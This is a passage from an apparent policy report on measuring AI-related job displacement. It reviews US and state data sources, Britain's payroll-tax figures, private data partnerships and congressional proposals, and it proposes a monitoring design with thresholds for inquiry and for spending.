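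Counts alone raise few privacy concerns. The burden would be moderate for a large company, which would need its managers to give a reason for each cut and each unfilled post. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the bill in November 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health, education and labour committee, where PolicySoup still lists it. In April, Representative Steven Horsford drafted a House version, also called the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026). Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

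### California's monthly tracker

California's unemployment claims tracker groups claims by the AI exposure of each claimant's last occupation and needs no new information from employers. The California Policy Lab, a research centre at the University of California, built the tracker with the state's Employment Development Department (EDD) and launched it in June 2026. Each month's figures are due 12 to 23 days after the month ends, according to the release calendar in California EDD's *AI and the Labor Market*.

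The first results showed no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations, but claims were higher among exposed graduates and in the San Francisco Bay Area. Hyman and colleagues, who developed the method, also found that exposed workers' claims rose in 2023 in the information industry and in professional services. Claims in professional services then stayed high relative to the rest of the state. Hyman told Route Fifty that the findings were "an early signal, not a call for any particular policy response" (*California has started to track AI-related job loss*, 2026).

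Employers can't easily manipulate the occupation data because workers file the claims, but they can affect the number of claims. Beech notes that some employers discourage former staff from applying, because claims can raise the employer's taxes. A firm that shrinks by not replacing workers who leave will also produce few claims.

The tracker's charts leave out people aged 16 to 25, the workers for whom payroll records gave the earliest warning, because there are too few claims to give a steady figure. Their numbers are still in the downloadable data. To protect privacy, the state also withholds any figure based on very few claims, which makes small occupations hard to follow. Nobody verifies the occupations that claimants choose, and late claims can change the figures for earlier months.

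Other states could copy the method cheaply if they record occupation in a usable form. They should publish both the number of claims in each exposure group and the rate per 1,000 workers, because the number also rises when more people work in exposed occupations.

### Occupation in wage records

Every American employer that pays unemployment insurance tax must tell its state each quarter who worked for it and how much they earned. Federal statistics on jobs by age and industry already use these wage records. If the records also listed each worker's occupation, the government could track employment among young programmers or claims clerks in nearly all firms, including those that don't use a large payroll processor.

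For *The case for enhanced wage records*, Evermore and Raderman (2026) interviewed officials from states that collect such details or were thought to. Alaska has collected occupation codes since the 1980s, originally to help train residents for better-paid work in oil and gas. South Carolina uses its records to find which occupations are short of workers. Several other states collected much less than the researchers had expected.

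Wrong occupation codes are the main problem. Some employers list everyone under a single occupation, so a hospital's cleaners and nurses appear as doctors. If a law firm did this and stopped hiring paralegals, the records would show a fall in the number of lawyers. Corrections can mislead too. When the firm fixed its codes, dozens of lawyers would seem to have become paralegals overnight. Analysts would need to exclude firms that had just changed their coding. Some states are considering asking for job titles instead and letting software assign the codes.

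Evermore and Raderman found that the payroll companies that file for employers dislike meeting different requirements in each state. A common format would reduce that burden. The America First Policy Institute's *Modernizing Employment Data Act* (2026), a model law for states, calls for an occupation code, the postcode of the workplace, hours paid, and whether the job is full-time, part-time or seasonal. Data on hours would be valuable because a firm can cut its workers' hours before it cuts any jobs.

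States already hold workers' names and Social Security numbers, so adding an occupation would not create a new file on anyone, but it would make a leak or misuse of the existing file more harmful. Firms' tax bills don't depend on the occupation field, so they have little reason to falsify it or to fill it in carefully.

Occupation data would show whether a change was happening in work that AI can do, which industry figures can't show, though it would not identify AI as the cause. In a podcast from NCSL, the association of American state legislatures, former Bureau of Labor Statistics commissioner Erica Groshen similarly said that to study technological change, you need to know what people do in their jobs. Money is a serious obstacle. Evermore and Raderman report that federal funding for the state agencies that would do this work has fallen by a third since the mid-2000s, after adjusting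 for inflation.

### Britain's payroll-tax figures

British employers report each worker's pay to HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, on or before every payday. The authority and the Office for National Statistics use these returns to publish a monthly count of employees on payrolls. They release the first estimate within about three weeks of the end of the month and revise it as late returns arrive. This is somewhat later than the American payroll survey, but the returns cover nearly all employees, so the agencies can produce separate figures for age groups, regions and industries.

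Using the system for statistics adds no burden because employers must file the returns anyway. The returns are also hard to manipulate, since leaving out a worker would be tax evasion. Brookings' *What works for employment records* describes real-time systems in several countries and argues that they reduce employers' paperwork, whereas the American system is fragmented and omits important details.

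However, British returns don't record occupation, so they can't separate a bank's junior analysts from its cashiers. In April 2025 the British government also raised employers' payroll taxes and the minimum wage, with an especially large minimum wage increase for workers aged 18 to 20. Any fall in the number of young people on payrolls since then could reflect higher labour costs rather than AI. The youngest adult group in the published figures, ages 18 to 24, also mixes students in part-time jobs with graduates starting careers. A government that combined Britain's filing schedule with Alaska's occupation codes would have most of what ADP's records offer, for nearly every employee.

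### Private data

Private companies can already supply data on occupation and age. Keith Sonderling, the acting Labor Secretary, told Axios that "the government does not have the data" and that his department had signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and others (*Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*, 2026). He promised to publish the findings.

The agreements seem to be part of the Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub*, which lists 41 founding partners. They include Indeed, Lightcast and LinkedIn, which have data on job advertisements; Ramp, which can see what its customers spend on AI; and UKG and Workday, which sell payroll and personnel software. ADP is not on the list. Together, the partners' data could show which firms use AI, which are hiring and who is on their payrolls, but linking the data on any one firm requires a shared identifier and each company's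 consent.

A related bill, the Workforce Transparency Act, would set up a permanent channel for companies to report AI use voluntarily to the Labor Department. They could submit totals showing which tasks people use AI for, where those people are, and how this changes over time, according to *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026), from Sen. Warner's office. The office's summary, *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), says companies may not submit information that identifies individuals. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the bill. It would give the government better measures of AI exposure, but the totals wouldn't show how AI use affected workers' jobs.

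Voluntary reporting can be selective. A company could share figures while AI was helping it grow, then stop sharing them when it began cutting staff. Even data supplied honestly can mislead, because suppliers' customers change and suppliers revise their methods for commercial reasons.

A contract can limit these problems. It should require the supplier to keep a fixed panel of firms alongside its full sample, save each month's data as first delivered, and run old and new methods side by side for a year before switching. It should also let the government publish results without the supplier's approval. Researchers need totals by age, occupation and region, so the supplier can remove names and combine small groups before sharing the data.

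The government may not need to buy data on job postings. Beech describes the National Labor Exchange, a database run by an association of state workforce agencies and an employers' group. It updates daily from company websites and state job banks, and researchers can apply to use it. It misses jobs that firms fill through referrals, but users don't have to rely on a private company's secret method for cleaning the data.

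### Linking the AI survey to employer records

The Census Bureau already holds businesses' answers about AI use, and a separate file that links workers to employers and records the workers' ages and earnings. Beech points out that the bureau hasn't connected the two. Linking them would let it compare hiring at firms that use AI with hiring at similar firms that don't, without a new survey.

The bureau's AI survey draws on a panel of 1.2 million businesses. If a quarter of them answered and a fifth of those used AI, the link would cover 60,000 adopters, compared with about 5,600 in the study based on Ramp's spending data. The bureau could also see where workers went after leaving an adopter, and whether rivals in the same industry grew or shrank.

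Such a link would provide the best evidence of causation among these options, but not proof, because firms that adopt AI were often growing faster beforehand. The employment records take at least four to six months to become available, so the results could confirm an earlier warning but not provide the first one. Until wage records include occupation, the link would show that a firm had hired fewer young people, but not whether it was hiring fewer programmers or fewer receptionists.

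Firms gain little by lying in a confidential survey, but they may not know the answer, and a yes-or-no question doesn't show how they use AI. The bureau should ask which business functions use AI and whether it completes tasks without a person, and it needs to keep the wording fixed. At a Senate hearing covered in PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Aims to Map AI's Impact on US Workforce*, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked for common definitions of AI adoption so that policymakers could "compare apples to apples". Beech says the AI questions in a separate yearly Census Bureau survey differ from one round to the next, so they can't reliably track a firm's adoption.

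### Proposals in Congress and from the SCSP–NVIDIA task force

Most current proposals favour better data and training. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, reviews six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026: the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, the Economy of the Future Commission Act, the Workforce of the Future Act, the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act and the AI Workforce Training Act. According to the brief, employers may be unable to attribute layoffs to AI reliably, and training schemes may be unable to grow quickly enough if the effects are sudden or severe. It recommends strengthening unemployment insurance and designing policies that governments can scale up as the effects of AI grow.

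The PREPARE Act would also pay for forecasts. Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) reports that the Act would provide $7 million over five years for a competition to develop tests of how well AI can automate or assist with occupational tasks. A second competition would reward accurate short-term forecasts of AI's effects on the labour market. A government could use the forecasters' scores to decide whose predictions to give weight to when setting thresholds.

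According to Sen. Kelly's office (2026), no law expressly authorises some of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' surveys, and another bill, the AI DATA Act, would protect several of them by adding that authorisation.

In December 2026 a task force run by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, and the chipmaker NVIDIA published 19 recommendations. SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans* recommends a partnership, led by the Labor Department and run by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, that would link data from companies, states and colleges and publish continuous indicators of AI adoption, hiring and wages. The task force also wants the government to set measurable thresholds in advance that would activate support for workers, though its summary gives no figures. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* reports that the support would include changes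 to unemployment insurance and AI-specific adjustment assistance, and that no government funding is confirmed.

NVIDIA makes most of its money from chips that run AI, so it benefits when AI spreads. Some of the recommendations, such as subsidised AI accounts for students and small businesses, would increase demand for its products. Waiting for thresholds could also suit the company better than taxes or limits on AI, especially if the thresholds were hard to reach. NVIDIA and SCSP are both founding partners of the Labor Department's hub, so they would also help supply the data. People who don't sell AI should therefore set the thresholds. NVIDIA's interests don't make the data proposal a bad one, and Beech, who has no such commercial interest, identifies much the same gaps.

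### A workable design

A monitoring system should use fast data to raise a question and slower, more complete data to answer it. Five series would be enough.

| Series | How often | Main comparison | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, hires and leavers by age and occupation, from at least two payroll processors | Monthly | Ages 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations, relative to ages 35–44 in the same occupations | First warning |
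| New job postings by occupation | Monthly | More and less exposed jobs in the same industry | Check on whether employers want fewer recruits |
| Unemployment claims per 1,000 workers | Monthly | Graduates in more and less exposed occupations | Detect layoffs |
| State wage records, with occupation where available | Quarterly | The same age groups, by industry until occupation is available | Confirm the payroll data |
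| AI survey linked to employment records | Every six months | Firms using AI and similar firms that adopt later | Test whether AI is involved |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) could publish all five together, with the Census Bureau supplying the linked results. Revenue per employee is too slow for routine monitoring but could help explain what is happening at particular large firms. BLS would use employers' declarations to identify firms to interview and would not add them up into a national total.

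### What should prompt a closer look

The bureau could open an inquiry when young people's employment in exposed work falls by more than 10% over three years, relative to both comparison groups. This threshold comes from Meng and Chen's study of official employer records, where nearly all three-year comparisons outside the 2007–2009 recession showed a change between −8% and +9%. A 10% threshold would therefore rarely have led to an inquiry without a recession. However, the three-year periods overlap, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. The bureau would also need to recalculate the threshold for the payroll data, which classify work by occupation.

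The bureau must also choose its adjustments before it sees the results. In the April 2026 figures from Chandar's *AI and Labor Market Trends* (2026), controls for interest rates, education and remote work reduced the ADP gap from 19% to 9%. An official who could choose the method afterwards could therefore put the gap above or below a 10% threshold. The unadjusted figure should trigger a closer look, since that takes little effort, and the inquiry should then report the adjusted figure.

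The inquiry could take 60 days. Analysts would check whether the fall came from a change in the sample, whether it reflected fewer hires or more leavers, and whether it also appeared in occupations where AI is of little use. They would then ask a few hundred firms, some with large falls and some without, for staff numbers by occupation and country, spending on contractors, and the tasks for which they use AI. Analysts would need the firms without large falls to tell whether AI use was more common where jobs had disappeared.

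### What should prompt spending

A government needs stronger evidence to justify spending, including evidence that people are worse off. If young people shut out of office jobs quickly find other work at similar pay, a large gap between occupations doesn't warrant much public money. The table sets out possible conditions and compares them with the latest evidence.

| Condition | Latest evidence | Met? |
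|---|---|---|
| Young workers' relative employment falls by more than 10% over three years | −16% in official employer records | Yes |
| Official records confirm this for two quarters in a row | An average of about −14% in the second half of 2025, by industry only | Probably |
| Affected people find it at least 5 percentage points harder to get work than before | Employment soon after graduation fell 5 points for the most exposed majors, but graduate unemployment did not rise significantly in summer 2026 | Unclear |
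| Firms using AI show larger falls than similar firms | Private studies conflict, and there are no linked official data | Unknown |

Meeting the first three conditions should be enough to justify funding help that doesn't depend on the cause, such as job-search support, longer unemployment benefits or subsidies for firms that hire beginners. A graduate needs the same help whether AI or high interest rates ended a firm's recruitment. The United States used to give special aid to workers hurt by trade only if officials certified that trade had contributed to their job loss. AI's contribution would often be even harder to establish.

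The fourth condition should apply only to measures aimed at AI, such as a tax on automation or aid reserved for workers AI has displaced. On present evidence, the government should therefore investigate further and prepare general support, but it has no good basis for AI-specific spending.

American unemployment insurance already has automatic triggers. States pay extra weeks of benefits if the share of covered workers claiming over a 13-week period reaches 5% and is at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. Support for young workers could begin and end in a similar way, and grow with the number of people affected. But unemployment benefits would not reach most people who have never had a job, so some of the money would have to go to hiring subsidies or paid training.

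### Burden, false alarms, private suppliers and politics

The only new information this design would routinely require from employers is each worker's occupation, though they will still object to the paperwork. If reporting it took a minute for each of about 160 million payroll jobs, the first filing would take roughly 2.7 million hours and cost a little over $100 million at $40 an hour. Later filings would mostly need occupation codes for new hires. Payroll companies could automate much of this, as ADP already matches job titles to official occupations. The cost per worker would be higher for small businesses without payroll software, so they should be allowed to submit a job title and leave the coding to the state.

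False alarms are unavoidable, but they matter less if each response is proportionate to the evidence. Suppose an inquiry costs $1 million and is worth $20 million if the displacement is real. The inquiry is worthwhile if the chance of real displacement is above 5%. A programme that costs $500 million and is worth $800 million if the displacement is real needs a chance above about 63%. If only 22% of warnings are right, as in the earlier example, the government should investigate every warning but not fund the programme until other evidence raises the chance above that level.

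But waiting for confirmation would delay help by six months to a year. A state therefore has a strong reason to prepare the programme in advance, so that designing it doesn't add another year after the data come in.

A government will find it hardest to avoid relying on a private supplier in the first few years, while wage records don't include occupation. Using two payroll processors would show whether a change was limited to one processor's clients, and saving the monthly data would preserve the history if a contract ended. Private data alone should never be enough to release money. Once wage records include occupation in most states, the private data would be useful mainly because it arrives sooner.

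Political pressure is a more serious threat, since both the government and its critics have a stake in the numbers. Axios reports that President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025 and accused her, without evidence, of rigging its data. Sonderling has said that many people no longer trust the bureau, and he expects AI mainly to assist workers and create new jobs. Senator Hawley, by contrast, has cited projections that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years (*Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025, from Sen. Warner's office). The order that made the Census Bureau ask about "Super Intelligence" shows how easily politicians can alter a survey.

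Legal protection for the surveys, as in the AI DATA Act, would help. So would fixed release dates and a published formula that ministers couldn't change without notice. The bureau should release the totals behind each indicator so that outsiders can recalculate it. A government could still ignore a warning or dismiss the people who issued it, but it would be harder to hide that a threshold had been crossed.
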